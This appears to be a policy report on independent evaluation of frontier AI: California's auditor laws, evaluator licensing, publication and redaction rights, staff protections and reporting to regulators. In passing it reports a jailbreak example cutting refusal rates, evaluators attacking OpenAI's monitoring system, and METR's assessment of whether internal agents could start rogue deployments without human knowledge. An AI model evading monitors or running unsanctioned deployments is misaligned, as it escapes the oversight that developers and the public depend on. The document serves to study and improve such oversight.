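The auditor's report must state the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence, and suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate. It must also cover whether the company followed its internal safety standards, as far as these fall within the audit's scope. The auditor must list anything within the scope that it didn't assess and any material gaps in its access.

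That last requirement would have been useful in SecureBio's rushed test of OpenAI's Astra model. But the requirement covers only what falls "within the scope of the audit", and SecureBio had narrowed its scope. An auditor that drops a subject early enough might not have to list it. The agency could fix this with regulations that require auditors to report the scope they first agreed to and every later change.

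The report goes to the audited company. AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to send it to the agency, but the auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years.

The agency may investigate after somebody reports a violation. If it finds one, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. A developer that received an overly lenient report has no reason to complain, and most outsiders won't have read it. Complaints are therefore most likely to come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation. But staff who believed their poor methods were sound wouldn't report them, and the law doesn't require the agency to look for violations on its own.

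#### Which evaluators must register

A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for an AI system to comply with state law. It's unclear how much red-teaming this includes. SecureBio's tests of a model's biology knowledge probably fall outside the definition, because they measure the model and not the company's controls.

An attack on a model's safeguards is harder to classify. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework promises certain safeguards, testing them for the developer might count as a covered audit.

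According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a draft of SB 813 defined covered audits more broadly, to also include any assessment against an advanced safety standard, even one that state law did not require. The legislature dropped this part, so much third-party red-teaming may remain outside the register even after 2029.

### California's IVOs

SB 813 comes closer to licensing. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs from the auditors that apply. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.

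An IVO may charge those companies market rates, as long as its pay doesn't depend on the result. Designation is more like a mark of quality than a licence, since the state can't stop an auditor from working just because it isn't an IVO.

One of these criteria is that an IVO should have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, and the agency will have to decide how strictly to read it. A strict reading would exclude any evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. It would make more sense to count needing permission as dependence only where the company could end the access before the evaluator finished its work.

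SB 813 could also include a form of accreditation. It requires the agency to judge applicants' expertise but doesn't specify how. A practical exam in which applicants look for planted flaws would fit the law and would show much more about their expertise than a list of qualifications.

The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The grounds it is to consider include false statements, poor records, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

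#### Yearly reports

Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods and describe any changes to its governance or funding sources relevant to its independence.

The law requires IVOs to report only changes in funding, so the yearly report needn't mention a donor who provided half of an IVO's income when it applied and still does three years later. The agency should therefore ask for a full list of funders in the application, including the original donors behind any pooled fund. IVOs may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

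#### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 also gives developers a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The lawyers writing for Mondaq find the exact meaning unclear but think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

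Critics worry that legal benefits like this one reward weak audits. A developer that wants protection in court would prefer an undemanding auditor, and SB 813 makes the existence of an audit relevant, whatever the auditor found. This criticism applies more to the 2025 version of the bill, which would have given certified developers much stronger protection against some injury claims.

The final wording is weak enough to answer most of the objection. A judge or jury can still decide that an audit was too narrow to matter. The injured person's lawyers could also ask for the auditor's report, which lists deficiencies and gaps. If the auditor had warned about the flaw that caused the harm and the developer had ignored the warning, the audit would probably hurt the developer's case. The remaining danger is that some developers will choose an auditor unlikely to put such a warning in writing.

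### The new deadlines

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought several of their deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Application rules and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Auditor register and a way to report misconduct | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
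| Ban on unregistered covered audits | Starts 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

The order sets December 2027 for the register, though Mondaq's summary gives both May and December. For 13 months after that, the register should be open, but unregistered auditors can still legally work.

Neither the law nor the order sets a date for designating the first IVO. Even if the agency designated one on the day it published its criteria, the first yearly report wouldn't be due before May 2028.

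### California's November proposals

Newsom's order also asked the agency for recommendations by 16 November on much tougher rules, such as requiring large developers to host IVOs on site. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four outside advisers, including Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI.

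The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends mandatory oversight. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and continually assess the models, with sufficient access to them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

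The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the advisers want California to consider having officials assign evaluators to developers. Developers would then no longer choose their own evaluators, a choice the two September laws do not restrict.

According to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the plan would also make companies prove that they comply with the rules. At present, if an evaluator can't tell whether a developer could shut down its model in an emergency because half of the records are missing, the evaluator can only call the result inconclusive, and the developer can carry on. Under the plan, the developer would have failed to prove compliance, and a court could make that proof a condition of further development. This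 would give developers a strong reason to grant evaluators good access.

CalMatters also reports a proposed surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, so it wouldn't make evaluators less dependent on developers. Spending some of it on re-checking audits would do more to improve their quality.

These recommendations need legislation. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom announced on 23 November that his administration had drafted bills, and that he wants lawmakers to pass them within 30 days, before he leaves office. The legislature returns on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has also backed independent verification.

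If lawmakers wait until next year, an ordinary law wouldn't take effect until January 2028. Wiblin describes two faster routes. A law could take effect on the day the governor signs it if it passes with a two-thirds majority in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority but would take effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin, who supports the plan, concedes that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth.

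### Other governments

Bills in Illinois and Massachusetts call for different kinds of checks. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), which republishes an Axios article, describes an Illinois bill that requires developers to adopt a safety framework and a third party to report each year on whether they follow it. A Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of the models every four months. Anthropic supports the Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI has supported a narrower version.

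A developer could satisfy the Illinois bill and still release a dangerous model if it followed a weak framework. The Massachusetts bill is better at catching that, but three evaluations a year could miss a model that a developer used internally between evaluations. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using IVOs.

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 to bring IVOs into federal law. Congress hasn't passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. An advantage of a federal system is that one approval could cover the whole country.

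The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets qualifications for evaluators but doesn't require a licence. Developers that sign it are supposed to look for evaluators with expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and good information security. The developer is the first to judge whether a candidate qualifies. A public list of licensed evaluators would make it harder for a developer to avoid external evaluation by claiming that no one qualified, because the European AI Office could ask why the developer had rejected everyone on the list.

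### Should private evaluators do this work?

The nonprofit Fathom was the source of SB 813, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Fathom favours having governments approve private evaluators and leave the testing to them. Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, developed a similar idea in 2019 under the name "regulatory markets". In their version, the government sets the result it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators that compete to find the best way to achieve that result. Companies have to hire one of these regulators.

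The main argument for this arrangement is speed, because a private evaluator can change a test within weeks. SB 813 passed its first Senate committee vote in April 2025, and its criteria for IVOs aren't due until May 2027. Between November 2025 and June 2026, outside evaluators tested at least three new OpenAI models. Tests written into the law would have been out of date before anyone used them.

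SB 813 is a much weaker version of a regulatory market, because California hasn't set an acceptable level of risk and no company has to hire an independent verification organization. It therefore offers little evidence about how a full one would work.

#### Competition for clients

Independent verification organizations (IVOs) may compete for developers' business by being lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reports. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, but a developer could still hire whichever approved IVO it expected to be most lenient.

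Supporters can reply that a licence gives an evaluator more to lose. A lenient IVO might please one developer, but if the state ended its designation, it could lose all its clients. This is a good argument if officials are likely to discover the leniency. Without re-checks, officials would depend on complaints, and the people best placed to complain would mostly be the IVO's own employees.

Officials also have to be willing to end an IVO's designation. If only three IVOs were qualified to test for biological risks, ending one designation would leave two to serve every developer. Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the number of very large accounting firms from five to four, and losing one of three evaluators would be even more disruptive. The agency could make the threat of punishment more believable by using smaller penalties, such as suspending an IVO from new work for six months or requiring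 a second evaluator to sign its reports.

Assigning evaluators, as the November report suggests, deals with the cause more directly. IVOs could still compete to develop better tests, because the agency could give more work to those that did well in exams and re-checks.

#### Different rules in each state

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, objects that separate state rules could fragment the market. Under the Illinois and Massachusetts bills, a developer would need one report on its framework and three evaluations of its models each year. California could add continuing assessments by IVOs it licenses itself, and an evaluator approved in one state might have to apply again in another.

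SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and to accept audits that companies obtained for substantially similar requirements. Developers could also ask one evaluator to write a single report that met the strictest state's rules. Neither solution would help if two states demanded incompatible methods, and only an agreement between the states or a federal law could prevent that.

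However, some duplication would be useful. If evaluators for Massachusetts and California tested the same model separately and reached different conclusions, regulators would learn that at least one evaluator had missed something or that the two had interpreted the evidence differently. States should share rules on paperwork and security clearance but keep some of the repeated testing.

#### Who writes the standards

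Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a committee that AB 1405 was premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a register of auditors without such standards would "breed distrust." The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants whose work lets people trust a company's finances.

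Bennett's objection still applies to the final law. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where none exist, two registered auditors can use completely different methods. But waiting for complete standards would leave the public knowing even less about who was doing the audits, and AB 1405 lets the agency add professional standards later.

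Whoever writes those standards will have a lot of influence. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both laws, which committed them to little because neither law requires developers to do anything.

The same few organisations also appear in much of the policy debate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's frontier AI law into practice, has 13 authors, including Conrad Stosz of Transluce and Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. People like these understand frontier models and evaluations, so excluding them would probably produce worse rules. The agency can take their advice but should publish it, and officials with no stake in the results should set the pass marks.

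### Who repeats an evaluator's tests

As far as public documents show, nobody routinely repeats third-party evaluators' tests of frontier models. Several evaluators may examine one model, but they usually run different tests. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but no equivalent body reviews METR's work.

Once a model is public, outsiders can rerun some tests on it. But they can't test the versions without safeguards or see the questions that SecureBio keeps private. Anyone rechecking the original results would need access to both, under the same confidentiality rules as the original evaluator.

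A re-checker would also need the exact version of the model. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for ten years, but it doesn't require developers to keep the model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns during training) takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Protecting that disk from thieves for several years would be harder, especially if the copy had no safeguards, so the developer should probably keep it on its own secure systems and let the re-checker work there.

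CAISI could plausibly re-check evaluators' work in the United States, because it already has agreements with developers and doesn't compete for their business. Universities could also do it, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Another IVO would have the right skills, but it might be too harsh on a rival, or too lenient on a firm that would later re-check the IVO's own work.

Re-checking one report in five would work poorly with so few evaluations. If an evaluator wrote six reports a year and softened one, the re-checker would have an 80% chance of missing it. The re-checker could instead repeat a small part of every evaluation, choosing that part at random after the evaluator had finished.

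Red-teaming is harder to repeat than a fixed test, but a reviewer can still retry a successful attack and check the logs to confirm that the team worked for the three weeks it reported.

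## Who decides what is published

METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system in July and August 2026, then gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and had let OpenAI remove sensitive information. They also couldn't independently disclose the cuts, though they expected more transparency in future work. Readers of the summary therefore can't judge how much important information it leaves out.

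### Four rights

A contract between a developer and an evaluator can settle four separate questions: whether the evaluator may publish, when it may publish, what confidential material the developer can remove, and who makes the final decision on the conclusions. Contracts often fail to separate these questions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers nearly everything the evaluator learns inside the company, the clause lets the developer block the whole report as well as remove secrets from it.

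Even one of these rights can be enough to mislead people. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model will help someone make a dangerous virus. When asked directly, the model refuses 98 of 100 requests. The evaluator then spends 40 minutes on a jailbreak, after which the model refuses only 11 of 100. The evaluator concludes that the safeguards wouldn't stop a determined attacker. The developer can't block or delay the report or change its conclusions, but it can remove confidential details of its safeguards, so it deletes the passage about the jailbreak. The published report still contains the conclusion, but the only refusal rate left in it is 98%, so most readers would think the evaluator was exaggerating.

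Each of the other rights would also let a developer limit the effect of an unfavorable report. A developer that controlled only the timing could delay the report for six months, until it had replaced the model. If it controlled only the conclusions, it could change "wouldn't stop a determined attacker" to "could be strengthened further" and leave both figures in, knowing that many people read only the conclusion. If it had the right to block publication, it could suppress the report without editing it.

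In the example, the developer has a legitimate reason to hide how the jailbreak works, but not the 11% result. A contract could let the developer remove the jailbreak instructions but not the results.

Some contracts do separate the rights. In 2026 Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR analyse roughly 250,000 conversations with its Claude models. It limited its right of review to four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The first three only let Anthropic remove material. The accuracy ground is harder to limit, because a company that dislikes a finding will often sincerely believe it is inaccurate. A safer contract would let the developer point out mistakes and let the evaluator decide whether to correct them.

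### What the developers asked for

In September 2026 Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have shifted its position in talks with some evaluators, according to one person.

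Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major. The summer exercise on its monitoring system had been stricter.

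A week later, Anthropic set out its three tiers of access, which also differ in publication rights. The table compares the lowest and highest tiers with two other arrangements from 2026.

| Arrangement | Can the developer stop publication? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator say about the cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Yes, the evaluator needs its approval | Anything, by withholding approval | SecureBio's own policy is to say whether they affect its conclusions |
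| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | No, it has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Narrowly defined material | METR can question them publicly without revealing what is missing |
| OpenAI's monitoring exercise (METR and Redwood) | The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | They couldn't independently disclose them |
| METR's pilot risk report | No, but a company could withdraw beforehand | Any non-public information about itself | METR mentioned those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions |

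Anthropic says it wants to approve what newer partners publish because they are still learning how its models operate and building a working relationship with the company. Inexperienced evaluators make mistakes, and a wrong claim about a biological danger could cause alarm. A right to comment would deal with such mistakes, but a right to approve also lets Anthropic block reports that are correct but embarrassing.

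The tier system also puts pressure on reviewers. According to Reuters, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after SecureBio finishes reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is therefore judging Anthropic's work just before Anthropic decides whether to promote it to a higher tier. Anthropic could remove this pressure by fixing the date of the promotion in advance, or by basing it on criteria such as security and competence that an outsider could check.

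### Routes to the public

The simplest way to publish an evaluator's findings is to summarize them in the developer's system card. The card comes out with the model, when most people are paying attention, and many of them will read nothing else. But the developer holds all four rights over the card's text. If the evaluator can't publish separately, it can't correct a summary that quotes only the mildest sentence of its report.

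SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Under its policy, developers "have no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings." If SecureBio removes trade secrets, it tells readers whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions. It also publishes corrections if it finds an error or changes its mind.

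This policy would protect the 11% in the example, but it could conflict with the first tier at Anthropic. If Anthropic withheld approval because a result looked bad, SecureBio would have to break either its policy or its agreement. There is no sign that this has happened, and SecureBio published its pilot review of Anthropic's earlier risk report. The policy also has a gap, since SecureBio promises a report only "where public disclosure is appropriate". It could commit to at least disclosing that each assessment took place.

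Other reports are negotiated with the developer. For the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI redacted non-public information, and METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The report opens with what METR calls a redaction summary statement, an assurance that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from cuts noted in the text.

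A statement like this is very useful because readers would otherwise have to guess. But it can't cover changes of emphasis. If an evaluator moves its most worrying finding from the opening paragraph to the twentieth page, far fewer people will read that finding, even though the developer has redacted nothing. The best remedy so far is to publish both versions, as METR (2026) also did with its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

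In that case METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report and commented on the redactions, which gives readers some protection against unjustified ones. But a company can also leave evidence out of a report altogether. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, although the section relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to exclude this material. A developer that publishes only a summary of its evidence has very little left to redact, so a reviewer should comment on what the developer left out as well as what it redacted.

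### METR's pilot risk report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's first industry-wide risk assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

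METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which parts of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

None of the four companies could veto the public report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit some reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments.

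In a footnote, METR also explains why the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. A company could leave for any reason, without METR disclosing it, at any time before the company approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

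METR says its need for good relationships with companies influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Careful writers would drop such claims anyway, and doing so biases the report only if equally weak claims that flatter a company stay in.

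Avoiding comparisons has a clearer drawback. If one of the four companies monitored its agents much less carefully than the others, customers and regulators would want to know which one, but anonymity would protect that company and leave the other three under suspicion.

#### What the silent exit does to the record

The option to withdraw matters because METR prepared the private reports before the companies approved any disclosures. A company could therefore have read METR's opinion of it and then withdrawn.

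Suppose ten companies join such a pilot and four have serious problems. If two of those four leave after reading their private reports, the public report covers the remaining eight companies, two of which have serious problems. Even if every finding in the report is accurate, readers would see a rate of 25% when the true rate is 40%.

Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot, but the design prevents outsiders from checking. METR's website, for instance, lists Amazon with the other four among the companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments. Amazon may well have taken part in a different pilot. If METR had promised to report how many companies began the pilot, outsiders could check.

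The best argument for the silent exit is that some companies might not have joined without it. A report on four companies with an exit option is probably more useful than a report on one company without one, particularly for a first attempt. METR says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. A reasonable next step would be to let companies leave only before they see their results.

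### What the published record leaves out

Since March 2023 METR has listed 15 reports on its evaluations of particular models. It produced 12 of them in partnership with the models' developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three are about Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which METR tested with no company involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* thanks xAI for access and tokens, but the list has no report devoted to an xAI, Google or Meta model.

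This doesn't mean that those models did badly, since METR has limited staff and some developers may not have asked for a published evaluation. The public knows most about the developers that cooperate most, so the longer list of known flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models doesn't prove that those models are worse.

An evaluator could let people see which assessments go unpublished by announcing each one when it begins. METR's confidentiality rules currently prevent this, because even its staff refer to unreleased models by codename. METR could instead publish a yearly list of its finished assessments, including those without a public report, since the existence of most models is no longer secret after a year.

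*Audit Cards*, a 2025 paper by Leon Staufer and colleagues, examined 24 published evaluation reports and found that most omitted important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, or kind of access. The paper proposes a standard card with six headings: who the auditor was, what the evaluation covered, the methods, the access and resources, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

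STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, covers the tests themselves, beginning with chemical and biological ones. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM calls for developers to give enough detail for an outsider to judge how rigorous a test was, and includes a three-page template. If a system card reports that a model scored 60% on a virology test, for example, readers also need to know how experts scored and what result would have worried the developer.

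Both papers came out before AEF-1, which calls for evaluators to disclose their access and any conflicts of interest. SecureBio's reports comply with it and also list the model versions tested and the dates of access.

### Reasons to withhold

Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as the exact questions that got a model to help with a chemical weapon. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, with "selective disclosure" of sensitive details such as effective jailbreaks and datasets on weapons or hacking. SecureBio also voluntarily withholds dangerous information, and may consult academics, civil society groups and governments about what to hold back.

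Restricting the full jailbreak to a few cleared specialists works well, because they could confirm that the published refusal rate was right and the public would lose almost nothing it needs.

Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because developers may train their models on them, deliberately or not. SecureBio gives developers only overall scores, so they can't identify and improve on particular tasks, and it doesn't share the solutions to its private tests. Another evaluator or a government institute would be a better audience for the full set of questions.

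Trade secrets are the hardest case because a conclusion can depend on them as evidence. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, redactions limited how it could present its more detailed estimates, Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The redactions also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis matters a great deal for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

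Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded in a post quoted by ETV Bharat that the cuts make METR's work harder for others to check. He justified them by citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers speed up. Commercial sensitivity would apply to almost any interesting fact about a company that is about to sell shares.

Showing the full study to a second group of experts would partly solve the problem. They could state publicly whether the evidence supported METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration without explaining what had caused it. But the public would have to rely on their opinion, with no more evidence to examine. This approach would also require experts who don't work for Anthropic's rivals. METR's right to challenge redactions in public is useful too, because if METR says readers need something Anthropic has withheld, people at least know what to press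 Anthropic to release.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators depend on a developer's staff to explain its systems and point out problems, so a report can be incomplete if employees are afraid to talk. That fear became a public issue around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in the Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

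Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang didn't describe a similar conversation, but she warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. In a joint letter, the three said that they had acted within the working norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also wrote that Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told an executive about it, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

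OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express printed the company's 9 October statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. In it, OpenAI said that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI declined to discuss details of individual cases. It said that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations.

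Both accounts can be true if the researchers shared something with an evaluator that they thought they were allowed to share and OpenAI thought they weren't. The remaining dispute is over whether the rules were clear at the time and whether OpenAI would have enforced them against less outspoken employees. Outsiders can't settle either question without the evidence, which OpenAI may have legal reasons to keep private. If Korbak is right that he received no details and nothing in writing, he couldn't have answered the accusation properly, but that doesn't prove the accusation was a pretext.

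Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC, 2026). If engineers read that METR's main contact lost his job over his dealings with METR, but don't know what he did wrong, they have good reason to answer the next evaluator's questions as briefly as possible.

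The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls the quality of those rules a key early test. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign an agreement with METR the following month, but it was narrower than METR had wanted.

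### Protection for staff who talk to evaluators

Existing law offers these employees little help. California's SB 53 protects staff at frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports of a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to a private evaluator. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees from retaliation, but it wouldn't have covered Korbak or Balesni either.

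In October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. This would help evaluators learn staff opinions, such as whether managers ignored a warning, but it would be less help in getting documents, because a company can usually trace who opened and shared a file.

A developer could solve much of the problem in its contract with the evaluator. The contract would state which subjects staff may discuss, which documents they may hand over, and who could answer questions about doubtful cases within a day. In it, the developer would also promise that nobody would lose their job over an honest mistake in sharing information with the evaluator. OpenAI says it is already very forgiving of good-faith mistakes, so it should find this easy to put in writing.

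Legislators could go further by extending SB 53's protection to staff who inform approved evaluators. Developers would object that evaluators also work for their rivals. But an approved evaluator would already be under a confidentiality agreement, and the protection could cover only information about safety risks, so a company could still dismiss someone who needlessly passed on its training methods.

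## How findings reach regulators

When an outside evaluator finds a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model, it normally tells the developer first and may tell no one else. None of the main AI laws in the UK, the United States or the European Union requires the evaluator to tell a government. Officials learn of the flaw if they find it themselves, the developer tells them, or they know enough to ask about it.

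The effect of a finding also depends on which officials receive it. Safety institutes, such as the UK's AISI and the American CAISI, test models and give advice, whereas a regulator can order a company to act and punish it for refusing. The European AI Office is a regulator, although it can also test models. If a safety institute discovered that a model gave working instructions for a nerve agent, it could warn the developer and its own ministers, but the developer could still release the model on schedule. A regulator with the right powers could stop the release or fine the company afterwards.

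A finding can reach a government by four routes:

- An institute tests the model itself. Officials see the result at first hand, but only for models that developers hand over.
- The developer passes on the evaluator's report. This costs the government very little, but the developer may send it late or leave parts out.
- The evaluator reports directly. This is the fastest route and avoids the developer's editing, but it may breach the evaluator's contract.
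- The regulator demands the documents. This can uncover things a developer would rather keep to itself, though officials usually need to suspect a problem before they know what to ask for.

Evaluators' warnings and regulators' power to demand files would work well together, because an evaluator could use a one-page warning to tell a regulator which of a developer's thousands of files to demand.

### The UK's voluntary agreements

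AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests unreleased models with the developers' agreement and has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. The UK has no regulator for frontier models to which AISI could refer a bad result. AISI publishes some of its findings and shares them with the developer, which decides what to fix. Because its staff work for the government, they can also brief ministers and security officials.

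AISI argues that government testers can use national security information in their evaluations. If intelligence officers knew that a terrorist group was stuck on one step of growing a pathogen, AISI could test whether a model helped with that step. A private evaluator would have to guess which step mattered.

In its first year AISI concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best available. This was a sensible use of a small staff, but it meant AISI could miss a slightly weaker model with much worse safeguards. A private evaluator that had tested such a model could warn AISI, but would normally need the developer's consent to discuss an unreleased model.

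### American testing agreements

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, also relies on agreements. Its predecessor signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), which called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

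Digital Policy Alert reports that the agreements allow testing in classified settings and that CAISI shares information so that companies can make voluntary improvements. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* says that companies will supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI would also need the finished version to test whether its safeguards work.

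If CAISI discovered this, the developer would decide how to respond. The administration didn't disclose the details of the agreements, so outsiders can't tell how early a developer must hand over a model or which other agencies may see the results.

In June 2026 Amodei argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

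#### The White House accord

Under the accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, outside evaluators report to an independent committee of the company's board, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The committee also oversees the internal safety teams and must make sure that problems get fixed. None of the accord's four layers of control requires anyone to report findings to the government.

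A board committee could be more useful than CAISI in an emergency because directors can stop a release. An evaluator who distrusted the executive in charge of a launch could report to the committee instead. But directors also have to consider the company's revenue, and if they decided to go ahead with the release, the evaluator would have nobody else to report to under the accord.

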